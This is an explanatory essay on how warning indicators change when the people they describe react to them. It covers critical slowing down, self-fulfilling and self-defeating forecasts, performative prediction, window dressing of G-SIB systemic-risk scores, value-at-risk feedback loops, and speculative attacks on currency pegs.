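# How warning indicators change when the people and AI agents they describe can read them

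## Tipping points, their statistical signs, and warnings that people react to

A warning indicator is a published or observable quantity meant to show that a system is close to a sudden, damaging shift. Bank supervisors compute such indicators for lenders, and ecologists compute them for lakes and fish stocks. Much of the theory behind them comes from the natural sciences, where the object under study does not react to being studied. But depositors, traders, and fishers whose catch a regulator may cut can read an indicator and change what they do, which changes the system. Reflexivity is this two-way link, in which the indicator describes the system and participants alter the system by reacting to the indicator.

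When people and AI agents can read a warning about the system they belong to, the warning may bring on the event, prevent it, or stop being informative. Working out which will happen requires both the mathematics of slow recovery near a tipping point and older work by sociologists and economists on predictions that alter their own outcome. These two bodies of theory developed separately.

### Tipping points and critical slowing down

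A tipping point is a level of stress beyond which a system moves to a very different state and does not easily return. In a fishery, heavier harvesting may shrink the stock gradually until, at some harvest rate, the stock collapses and a small cut in the harvest does not bring it back. The collapse is hard to foresee because the stock may look almost normal until shortly before it. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued that the recovery rate changes earlier, in systems as different as fish populations and epileptic brains. The recovery rate is the speed at which a system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance.

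Critical slowing down is the fall of a system's recovery rate towards zero as the system nears some kinds of tipping point. In the kind that mathematicians call a fold, the system has a stable resting state and, some distance away, an unstable state that marks the limit beyond which it no longer returns to rest. Rising stress moves the two states together until they meet at the tipping point. In the simple example that Scheffer and colleagues work through, the recovery rate is proportional to the distance between the two states, so it reaches zero where they meet. In more realistic models the rate may not be proportional to this distance, but recovery still slows progressively, typically starting far from the threshold.

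Nobody can safely shove an economy in order to time its return. Random disturbances do the shoving instead, and they leave traces in ordinary data. Take the simplest noisy system, with x for its deviation from rest, λ for its recovery rate and σ for the size of the noise:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

The term dW stands for random shocks that are independent from one instant to the next. The noise adds variance at the rate σ², while the pull towards rest removes it at 2λ times the current variance. The two rates balance when the variance equals σ²/(2λ). The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation of the series with itself a time step Δt earlier, is exp(−λΔt), because a deviation shrinks by that factor over the step and the shocks that arrive meanwhile are independent of it.

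With σ = 1 and Δt = 1, a recovery rate of λ = 1 gives a variance of 0.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.37. When λ falls to 0.1, the variance rises to 5 and the autocorrelation to 0.90, so the system fluctuates more widely and each reading depends more on the one before. Scheffer and colleagues also derive rising variance and autocorrelation for a system that receives one shock per time step. If r is the autocorrelation, the variance of that system is σ²/(1 − r²), which is about 1.2 and 5.5 at the same two recovery rates. In their simulation of a harvested population, the correlation between successive states rises from 0.76 far from the threshold to 0.90 near it, and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.091.

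An analyst removes the slow trend from a series, slides a window along what is left, and computes the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation (the autocorrelation over one time step) inside each window. A rise in both counts as the warning, because either can mislead alone. For example, doubling the noise strength σ from 1 to 2 at a recovery rate of λ = 1 quadruples the variance to 2 with no loss of resilience, but leaves the autocorrelation at 0.37. The two signs together can still mislead. A large enough outside shock can topple a system that was recovering quickly, with no slowing to detect beforehand, and Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals also tend to appear before thresholds where the system changes steeply but without a catastrophic jump.

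All of this assumes that the system's participants do not read its indicator. The derivation by Scheffer and colleagues requires that the recovery speed not depend on the system's current deviation. Once participants watch the variance and act on it, λ and σ respond to the past behaviour of x, and analysts can no longer use the formulas to infer the underlying stress from the observed series. Participants who push back against every deviation add to the recovery rate, so the variance falls although the stress has not. Frightened participants can raise σ.

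### Predictions that change what they predict

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of how people's reactions to a prediction can make it true. In his example, set in 1932, depositors at the Last National Bank, a sound institution, come to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails by the end of the next day. The bank is fictional, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out, but the mechanism does not depend on the particular bank, and Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. He contrasted such predictions with those of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

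In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", but he did not pursue it. Philosophers usually illustrate it with wheat. An economist forecasts an oversupply and a fall in price, the growers believe the forecast and switch land to other crops, and the oversupply never comes. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) bases a definition on this case. A theory is self-defeating for a group of agents if it predicted some quantity correctly at an earlier time, the agents now believe its prediction, that belief explains their reaction, and the reaction is enough to make the new prediction false. Requiring an earlier success lets a forecaster consult a track record, while other definitions depend on what would have happened if nobody had heard the prediction, which nobody can observe. This helps less with warnings of rare collapses,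 because the track record may contain one event or none.

Looser definitions suit warnings better, because most warnings concern probabilities. A warning is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event it warns of more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Both kinds occur in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the subject in machine learning, describes models that predict which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. A high score triggers follow-up care, which may keep the patient at home. The review also describes models that predict death. A high score from one of these can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

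Harel holds that self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for prediction, since they can only help a prediction come true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, see this as the danger, because a prediction that makes itself true produces no error signal, and so neither people nor machines have any reason to correct it. Their example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police patrol the predicted area more heavily and record more crime there, whether or not more crime took place. Harel is asking whether a correct prediction can exist, and the point holds for that question. King and Mertens's observation matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a warning, because a false alarm that destroys a solvent bank will be recorded as a successful warning.

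The effect of a reaction on a forecast's accuracy also depends on whether the forecast gives a direction or an exact figure. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* reproduces a scheme by the sociologist Richard Henshel that makes this distinction. If a central bank forecasts only that inflation will rise, and workers and firms respond by raising wages and prices, the forecast becomes more accurate. If the bank named an exact figure, the same response may push inflation past it. A reaction that works against the forecast makes either kind of forecast less accurate, unless the forecaster has allowed for it.

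### The stable forecast

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that, under certain conditions, a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Harel explains the argument with a graph that has the announced value on the horizontal axis and the value that results after everyone has reacted on the vertical axis. A forecast is stable, meaning it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, wherever the reaction curve meets the 45-degree line. If the quantity has finite lower and upper limits, the curve starts on or above that line and ends on or below it, so a curve without jumps must meet it somewhere. (For several quantities at once, the same conclusion requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.) Herbert Simon applied the proof to election forecasts, also in 1954.

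A straight line is enough to see how this works. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the true probability a + bp. The number a is the risk that would remain if the forecaster announced zero, and b measures the reaction: positive when the warning feeds the event, negative when it works against it. The announcement is correct when p = a + bp, which gives

p = a/(1 − b)

A forecaster who does not know a or b could start by announcing 0.25, observe how often the event then happens, announce that frequency, and repeat the process.

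| a | b | Stable forecast | Successive announcements | Stable forecast if a rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25, 0.225, 0.213, 0.206, … | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25, 0.175, 0.213, 0.194, … | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.40, 0, 0.60, 0, 0.60, … | 0.23 |

All three cases have the same stable forecast, 0.2, which would be correct if announced. With b = 0.5 the announcements approach it from one side, and with b = −0.5 they approach it from alternating sides. Each round multiplies the error by b, so with b = −2 an error of 0.05 grows to 0.10 and then 0.20, until the announcement reaches the floor at zero and then alternates forever between 0 and 0.60. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists, but repeated correction finds it only when b lies between −1 and 1. A forecaster can do better by making smaller corrections. With b = −2,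 moving only a third of the way from the last announcement to the last observed frequency leads from 0.25 to 0.2 in a single step. But the forecaster has to know roughly how strong the reaction is to choose the right size of correction.

The last column of the table matters more for warning indicators. When a rises by 0.1, the stable forecast rises by 0.1/(1 − b). A self-fulfilling reaction with b = 0.5 doubles the increase, and a self-defeating one with b = −2 cuts it to a third. A published risk of 0.2 may therefore reflect an underlying risk of 0.1 in the first case or 0.6 in the second. The more strongly people respond to warnings by taking precautions, the less the correct warning rises as the danger grows. The warning still forecasts the event accurately, but it becomes a poor gauge of the underlying stress. If people in the second case stop taking precautions because the published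 risk is low, the risk rises to 0.6.

If a small random shock is added to every round of announcement and reaction, the announcements follow the same step-by-step process from which Scheffer and colleagues derive their signs of critical slowing down. The mean is a/(1 − b), the lag-1 autocorrelation is b, and the variance is σ²/(1 − b²). If people begin to follow the forecast more closely, so that b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises about fourfold and the autocorrelation reaches 0.9. The slowing is real, but it occurs in the loop of expectations, with no change in the underlying physical or financial system. For b = −0.9 the variance is just as high but the autocorrelation is −0.9, so an analyst who waits for the autocorrelation to approach one would miss that the loop is close to breaking into swings.

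### What sets the sign and size of the reaction

When the event consists of many people doing the same thing, b is positive if each agent benefits more from acting when more of the others act, and negative if each benefits less. Game theory calls these actions strategic complements and strategic substitutes, respectively. A small model gives the straight line used above. Let p be the share of people whom the forecast expects to act, and let each person who acts receive a benefit of a + bp. People differ in how large a benefit they need before they act, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone whose threshold is below the benefit acts, so if people believe a forecast of p, a share a + bp of them will act.

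Withdrawals from Merton's bank are complements. The more depositors withdraw, the less remains for those who wait, so b is positive and the forecast of a run encourages one. Decisions to plant wheat are substitutes, because each additional grower lowers the price for the others, so b is negative and the forecast of a glut discourages planting. With strong complements, the reaction curve can bend enough to meet the 45-degree line more than once. "The bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" may then both be stable forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem shows that at least one correct forecast exists, but not which of several will come true.

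The distinction does not cover every case. When the hospital's staff respond to a readmission score, patients are not weighing one another's choices, and b is negative because the staff want to prevent readmissions and are able to. The sign of b is uncertain in elections, where voters may move towards the candidate who is ahead in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published work differs on how strong each effect is.

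In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that the same model or prediction can alter its target a lot or not at all, depending on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. All three can change within days, so b is hard to treat as a constant. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, argues that the concern for method should be fragility, meaning relations that hold only intermittently and are hard to predict, rather than reflexivity itself. The straight-line model partly supports this, because a forecaster can solve for the stable forecast only if b is steady and known. The argument is less convincing for self-fulfilling warnings, which can do damage even when b is steady. Economists found a related instability when they tried to base policy on statistical regularities, and they describe it with Goodhart's law and the Lucas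 critique.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when retraining models. Suppose a bank fits a model to past loans and charges applicants with high risk scores more interest, which makes some of them default. The next year's data then differ from the last year's, and the bank fits the model again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) treat this as a loop in which the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Such a model generalizes the stable forecast, and retraining corresponds to announcing the last observed frequency.

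Their main theorem gives a condition for retraining to settle. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β a bound on how quickly the slope of the loss function (the penalty for wrong predictions) changes, and γ a measure of how sharply that function curves around its minimum. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. For a forecaster who announces one probability and is scored by squared error, β equals γ and ε is the size of b, so this is the condition found above, that b lies between −1 and 1.

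Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the assumptions can be dropped. When ε reaches γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. If the loss function has no curvature, retraining can fail for any positive ε, because the slightest change in the data can move the best fit from one extreme to the other. Stability therefore depends on how the forecaster updates the model as well as on how weakly people react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says that most earlier work on convergence assumes a limit on how sharply the data respond to the model, and warns that retraining can quickly destabilise when the response has jumps.

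A stable model need not be the one with the smallest errors, so rewarding forecasters for accuracy can reward exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. The forecaster sees a feature that is either +1 or −1 and announces a chance of heads of one half plus θ times the feature. The true chance is one half plus (μ + εθ) times the feature. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), which has the same form as a/(1 − b), but the choice with the smallest expected squared error is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and the feature at +1, the stable forecaster announces 0.75, which is also the true chance. The error-minimising forecaster announces 0.83 when the true chance is 0.77, but has a lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. *Dissecting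 Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that in general neither property implies the other.

### When no correct forecast exists

Everything so far has assumed that reactions to a forecast have no jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 whenever it is one half or more. This would happen if the public took fully effective precautions once the announced risk reached 50 percent and none below that. Every announcement is then wrong, and repeated retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 without end. Alarm thresholds and rules that trigger automatic action can make real reactions jump in this way.

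Researchers disagree about how often no correct public prediction exists. Grunberg (1986), returning to the subject after three decades, maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found a narrower guarantee in a model of markets under uncertainty. Unless the forecaster relies on a very restricted class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Harel gives everyday examples of jumps. A town with ten voters can give a candidate 60 or 70 percent of the vote but not 62.4, and shoppers treat $40 differently from $39.99. The voting example is more of a problem for forecasts of an exact share than for warnings, since the probability that a candidate wins can vary smoothly even among ten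 voters. Harel also accepts that a jump removes only the guarantee that a correct prediction exists, since the curve may still meet the line somewhere else.

Harel calls these reactions weak, because the forecaster could in principle work them out and nobody is trying to prove the forecast wrong. Two other kinds cause forecasters more trouble. In a strong reaction, somebody responds with an invention that no earlier data could have revealed, so the forecaster cannot draw a reaction curve in advance. For example, an engineer who hears that an asteroid will strike might devise a way to stop it. In a vicious reaction, somebody sets out to falsify the forecast. Because the forecaster has to move first, the opponent can choose any outcome other than the announced one, and every forecast fails. Grunberg and Modigliani thought this case was empirically unimportant. Harel suggests that firms under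 price caps may create shortages on purpose to discredit the official who set the cap, but concedes that such conduct would be hard to verify, so this remains only a plausible mechanism.

Philosophers in the same debate also considered whether the one reacting must be human. In 1956 Adolf Grünbaum described a missile whose computer predicts a miss and sends the missile new instructions that make it hit. R. C. Buck objected that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Harel agrees with Buck that beliefs are required and judges that humans are the only agents known so far, but sees no reason in principle why advanced artificial intelligence could not have beliefs. The answer affects what counts as an agent but not the value of a/(1 − b), which depends only on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast.

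## Banks scored on systemic risk

The reactions described so far change the event being forecast. People can also change the indicator without changing how likely the event is. Large banks have a reason to do this, because supervisors score them on systemic importance (the damage their failure would do to the financial system) and require more capital from those with high scores. Two arguments from 1970s monetary economics explain why using a measure for policy can make it less reliable. They identify different causes and call for different remedies, though writers often treat them as one.

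### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, which had tracked spending closely in earlier data. The relationship then broke down. In a recollection reprinted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart concedes that the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust would have weakened it anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the monetary measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This remark, which he meant as a throwaway line, became known as Goodhart's law.

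Later work gave the remark some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a comparison by Andersen of several monetary measures across developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones, which are a rough control group because they went through the same oil shock. But central banks presumably picked the measures that had fit best in the past, and some of that fit was probably luck, so the fit of the targeted measures would have worsened more than that of the rest even if nobody had reacted to the targets.

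Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) is about forecasting the effects of a new policy. A model fitted to past data summarises how people decided under the old policy. Their decisions depend on what they expect from policy, so a new policy changes the model's equations. Consumption was one of his examples. A household that spreads any gain evenly over the future and can earn 5 percent interest would spend about $48 more a year after a single $1,000 tax rebate, but $1,000 more a year after a permanent tax cut of $1,000 a year. An economist who used the response to rebates to predict the effect of the permanent cut would underestimate it by a factor of about twenty.

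In this example, the household's decision rule changes with the policy, but the income figures are still accurate and nobody is trying to influence them. An economist who understands what the household wants can work out the new rule. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once somebody uses it for control. Better modelling of behaviour helps less with this problem, and the remedy is a measure that people cannot change without also changing the thing it measures. The two problems overlap, since a bank's decision to adjust its figures is also a response to policy. But a supervisor who has only the adjusted figures has lost information that no new estimate can recover.

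### How the score works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for national supervisors, first published its scoring method in 2013. As its consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (2024) sets out, the method uses 13 indicators in five categories, each with a weight of 20 percent: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to replace the bank's services. The sample consists mainly of the world's 75 largest banks. For each indicator i, a bank's amount xᵢ is divided by the sample total Xᵢ, and the score is the weighted sum of these shares in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

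score = Σ wᵢ × 10,000 × xᵢ/Xᵢ

A bank that scores 130 or more counts as a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, though supervisors can use their judgement to place a bank in a different group from the one its score implies. Each G-SIB must hold extra common equity (shareholders' money, the first to absorb losses), set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge starts at 1 percent and rises with each 100-point band to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and then 3.5 percent. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the November 2026 list has 29 banks and that JPMorgan Chase is the only one at 2.5 percent. Regulators try to keep the top band empty, as a deterrent to further growth.

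Three of the indicators (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are flows that accumulate over the year. The other ten are stocks, which banks report as they stand on the last day of the financial year. Every bank knows this date in advance, but it was convenient because banks close their books then and auditors check them. More frequent figures would cost more to produce, and the Committee accepts that some items are hard to value often, such as Level 3 assets, whose prices come largely from models.

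Suppose a bank scores 232 and holds 6 percent of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, measured by notional value (the face amount on which payments are calculated). This indicator has a weight of one fifteenth, so it contributes 40 points. If the bank cuts its derivatives by a tenth for the last week of December and the other banks do nothing, its share falls to 5.43 percent and its score to about 228. The new score is below the boundary at 230, so the bank's surcharge falls from 1.5 to 1 percent. With risk-weighted assets of $500 billion, the bank needs $2.5 billion less capital, although it held fewer derivatives for only one week of the year.

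The score is relative, so when one bank cuts its derivatives, the other banks' scores rise. If every other bank cut its derivatives by a tenth and this one did not, its score would rise by about 4 points. If every bank made the same cut, no score would change, but any bank that stopped on its own would be worse off. The shares always add up to 100 percent, so if the largest banks understate their importance, the other banks' scores must overstate theirs.

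### Evidence of window dressing

Window dressing is the accounting term for temporarily improving figures around a reporting date. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end and so lower their surcharges. The reductions are larger at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets are easier to adjust. The link with incentives is stronger evidence of window dressing, since banks with flexible balance sheets may be less active in December anyway. The journal version, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), warns that withdrawing services at year-end may also harm the markets that rely on them.

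A 2021 paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimated that, without window dressing, up to 13 banks in the European Union would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements, according to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024).

The Basel Committee then commissioned its own analysis, using a quantitative impact study, in which banks supply data so that the Committee can gauge the effects of its rules. Naylor and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* and note that earlier work covered limited samples of banks and limited periods. Using more comprehensive bank-level data, they attribute about half of the year-end contraction in derivatives to the incentives in the scoring method. That half amounts to 3 to 5 percent of global activity each year, which implies a total contraction of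 roughly 6 to 10 percent.

In their reply to the consultation, the trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA wrote that they did not believe the proposal rested on robust evidence of window dressing. Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, including clients who close positions and levies that some countries calculate from year-end balance sheets. This is a good argument against treating the whole dip as manipulation, but a weaker one against an estimate that already attributes half of the dip to other causes.

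Some of the banks' response may be what regulators wanted. A bank that permanently sells a business to escape a surcharge has made its own failure less damaging. BusinessLIVE also reports on a Committee study that found the role of these banks had shrunk over the past decade. But the Committee would need figures from dates the banks had no reason to prepare for before it could credit the score with that result.

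### Averaging over the year

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed to replace year-end values of the ten stock indicators with averages over the year. It preferred to average daily values but asked for views on using monthly or quarterly ones. The choice of frequency matters a good deal, as the table shows for a bank that cuts an indicator by a tenth for a week at a time.

| Values used | Fall in the reported figure after one week's cut at year-end | Weeks of cuts needed for the full 10 percent fall |
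|---|---|---|
| Year-end | 10% | 1 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 2.5% | 4 |
| Average of month-ends | 0.8% | 12 |
| Average of all days | 0.2% | 52 |

With quarter-end averaging, a bank can still get the full reduction in its score by shrinking for four weeks a year. Daily averaging requires it to stay smaller all year, so the lower score reflects a real reduction in size. The Committee also considered allowing less frequent averaging for items that are hard to value, but noted that this could shift window dressing towards those items.

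The Committee proposed a start date of January 2027. Its members discussed the comments in November 2024, according to Markets Media's *Basel Committee reaffirms expectation to implement Basel III in full*, but no final standard appears to have followed. The Basel Committee (2025) still calculated that year's scores from year-end data, and its web page listed the proposal as a closed consultation in late August 2026.

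The United States has gone further, though its work was unfinished at the start of December 2026. Each of its eight G-SIBs receives two scores, and the one that gives the higher surcharge applies. Method 1 follows Basel. Method 2 includes short-term wholesale funding and multiplies each bank's amounts by fixed coefficients, so one bank's window dressing does not raise another's score. According to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), which presents the largest US banks' case, the drawback is that Method 2 scores rise with the economy even when a bank's market share stays constant.

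In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to update those coefficients and to use average values for several indicators that it now measures on a single date. Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework* describes these as daily or monthly averages over the calendar year. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), the proposal would also set surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, dropping below a boundary would then reduce required capital by $0.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. But there would be more boundaries, and more banks would be near one, so smaller steps would spread the incentive to window-dress across banks. Only averaging would remove that incentive.

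The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comments on the proposal and related capital rules. Governor Michael Barr, who dissented, called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise". He estimated that the G-SIBs would save around $60 billion in capital (Schroeder, 2026, *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*). Averaging alone would raise the scores of banks that shrink in December, so the package would tighten how risk is measured but reduce the capital banks must hold against it.

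In mid-November the Federal Reserve told a court that the capital rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) described the Fed as preparing to finalize both the capital rules and the surcharge. If the Fed acts before the Basel Committee, US banks' averaged amounts may be divided by global totals that other banks have reduced for year-end. The trade associations had asked in 2024 that national regulators wait for the Committee.

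### Value-at-risk limits and forced selling

Window dressing lowers an indicator without changing the risk, but firms that obey limits on value-at-risk (VaR) can raise the risk itself. VaR is the loss that a firm expects not to exceed on, for example, 99 days out of 100. If returns follow a normal distribution, it equals 2.33 times the daily volatility times the value of the assets. Many firms cap VaR as a share of their equity, and since the 1990s regulators have let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses.

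A hypothetical firm has assets of $100 million, debt of $90 million and equity of $10 million. Daily volatility is 1 percent, so its VaR is $2.33 million, exactly at its limit of 23.3 percent of equity. Some turbulent days then raise measured volatility to 1.25 percent but leave prices unchanged overall. The firm may now hold only $80 million of assets, so it sells $20 million and repays debt. If it is the only seller and the price holds, it needs to sell no more and is safer than before.

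Now suppose that many firms have the same balance sheet and the same limit, and that buyers will absorb all their sales only at a price 3 percent lower. After selling the same quantity, each firm has assets of $77.6 million, debt of $70.6 million and equity of $7 million. The smaller equity alone would cut its permitted assets to $56 million. The fall in price also raises estimated volatility. Under a common rule that gives the latest squared return a weight of 6 percent and the previous variance 94 percent, the estimate rises to 1.42 percent, which cuts permitted assets further, to about $49 million. Each firm must therefore sell another $28 million, more than in the first round.

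In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), Jón Daníelsson proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. The model relies on past data from a market in which firms did not all have to sell on the same signal. Daníelsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand simulated a market with this mechanism in *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics* (2004). Prices fell further and were more volatile when traders faced VaR limits than when they did not. Such simulations show that the loop can occur, but its strength in a real market depends on how many firms are close to their limits and how similar their models are. In the example, a volatility estimate that weighted the past 250 days equally would reduce the second sale from $28 million to $22 million. The remaining sales come from the loss of equity, which a slower estimate does not prevent.

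Each firm's forced sale tightens the other firms' limits, so forced sales have the effect of strategic complements. If outside news produces volatility a and the firms' reaction adds b times the volatility they measure, the total is a/(1 − b), as for the stable forecast. If b is 0.5, the firms' own reaction causes half the volatility. The high reading is still accurate, so checking the model against the day's losses may reveal little wrong with it.

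The loop also runs in calm markets. At a volatility of 0.8 percent, the original firm may hold $125 million of assets on the same $10 million of equity, so low readings allow debt to build up. An analyst who follows the theory of critical slowing down and waits for the variance to rise could therefore see the lowest readings while the market is becoming more fragile.

### Whether a gamed score is still informative

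A measure can still be useful when there is evidence that banks manipulate it. If every bank trimmed its stock indicators by the same proportion, each bank's share of the total would stay the same and the scores would lose no information. They lose information only to the extent that some banks trim more than others. If a bank scoring 232 cut all ten of its stock indicators by a tenth while its rivals did nothing, it would lose about 20 points, on a list that runs from 130 to above 430. Regulators can still use the score to tell JPMorgan Chase from a bank near the bottom of the list. The score is unreliable for a bank within 20 points of a boundary, which matters because the surcharge changes only at boundaries.

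Comparing year-end and averaged scores for the same banks would show how much is lost. The Basel Committee's proposal included a transitional year in which banks would report both. If the two rankings nearly agreed and few banks changed bands, the reply would hold for most purposes. The flow indicators are another check, because a week of inactivity hardly affects a year's payments. A bank whose derivatives shrink every December while its annual trading volume keeps growing deserves a closer look.

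It is harder to establish whether the score still tracks the damage that a bank's failure would do, because G-SIBs very rarely fail and the surcharge is meant to keep it that way. Researchers could instead measure how far other banks' share prices fall when one bank gets into difficulty, and relate that to the bank's score. They would then use old accounts to calculate scores for the years before 2013 and see whether the relationship was closer when no capital requirement depended on the score. If the relationship weakened markedly after 2013, and more for the stock indicators than for the flow indicators, that would be good evidence that Goodhart's law applies to the score.

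## Speculative attacks on currency pegs

A currency peg is a government's promise to exchange its currency for foreign money at a fixed rate. The central bank keeps the promise by selling foreign reserves to anyone who wants to leave the currency, so the level of reserves is the obvious warning indicator. In a speculative attack, speculators rush to buy those reserves before the peg breaks. Unlike banks that trim their systemic-risk scores to look safer than they are, these speculators stand to profit if the peg breaks, and their own trades can break it.

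### How anticipation moves the date of collapse

*A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a pattern common to many currency crises. Reserves decline gradually until speculators suddenly buy what is left, generally well before the gradual decline would have exhausted them. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a linear version of the model in 1984, and *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) derives it. In this model, the government covers its budget deficit by having the central bank create credit. People do not want to hold the extra money at the fixed exchange rate, so they exchange it for reserves, which fall by as much as credit grows.

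Let s be the price of foreign currency, so that a higher s means a weaker domestic currency, and choose units in which the peg is s = 1. The money supply M is the sum of reserves and domestic credit, D. People need more money when prices are higher, and prices move with s. They want less money when they expect the currency to lose value, and α measures how strongly they react:

M = s − α ds/dt

While the peg holds, s and M both stay at 1. If credit grows by μ a year, reserves must fall by the same amount.

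The date of the collapse depends on the shadow exchange rate, the rate that would hold if reserves were gone. All money would then be domestic credit, so D = s − α ds/dt. Credit grows steadily at μ, and the exchange rate that satisfies the equation grows at μ as well, which gives a shadow rate of D + αμ. With initial reserves of R, credit starts at 1 − R, so after t years the shadow rate is 1 − R + μt + αμ. It reaches the peg at

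T = R/μ − α

With R = 0.6, μ = 0.1 and α = 2, the shadow rate starts at 0.6 and reaches 1 in year 4. Speculators who attacked in year 3 would pay 1 for foreign currency that was worth only 0.9 once the exchange rate floated. If they all waited until year 5, the foreign currency would be worth 1.1, and anyone who bought just before the rest would instantly make 10 percent. The others would foresee this and buy earlier, until the attack had moved back to year 4, when the gain is zero. At that moment people begin to expect a depreciation of 0.1 a year and want to hold 0.2 less money, so they exchange that amount for the last 0.2 of reserves.

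Without an attack, the reserves would have lasted six years, but that forecast is correct only if nobody acts on it. Year 4 is the forecast that stays correct when people act on it. The next table shows how this date changes with each of the three numbers.

| Initial reserves R | Credit growth μ | Sensitivity α | Years that reserves alone would last | Year of the attack | Reserves left at the attack |
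|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 |

The reserves left at the time of the attack equal αμ, regardless of the initial stock. An analyst therefore needs to know both credit growth and people's sensitivity to expected depreciation to name a safe level of reserves. At reserves of 0.4, the country in the first row has two years left, while the country in the third row is already under attack. Sensitivity is harder to estimate than credit growth because it has no visible effect until people start to expect a depreciation.

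Reserves fall in a straight line and then drop to zero all at once, so their path doesn't help predict the timing of the collapse either. The model also doesn't produce critical slowing down. The peg keeps the exchange rate constant, so its variance is zero until the collapse, and nothing in the model makes ordinary shocks to credit larger or more persistent as the date approaches.

### Attacks that the formula does not fit

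Greek reserves had generally been rising before speculators attacked the drachma in May 1994. Rumours had spread that the government would lift its last controls on short-term capital and might devalue. In a single week the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves, to support the currency. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185 percent a year. Borrowing drachmas for a week at that rate costs about 3.6 percent, so selling them is profitable only if the currency falls by more than that within the week. The attack failed. Flood and Kramer suggest that it came when speculation had become cheap and failed when it became expensive. The formula for T does not include that cost.

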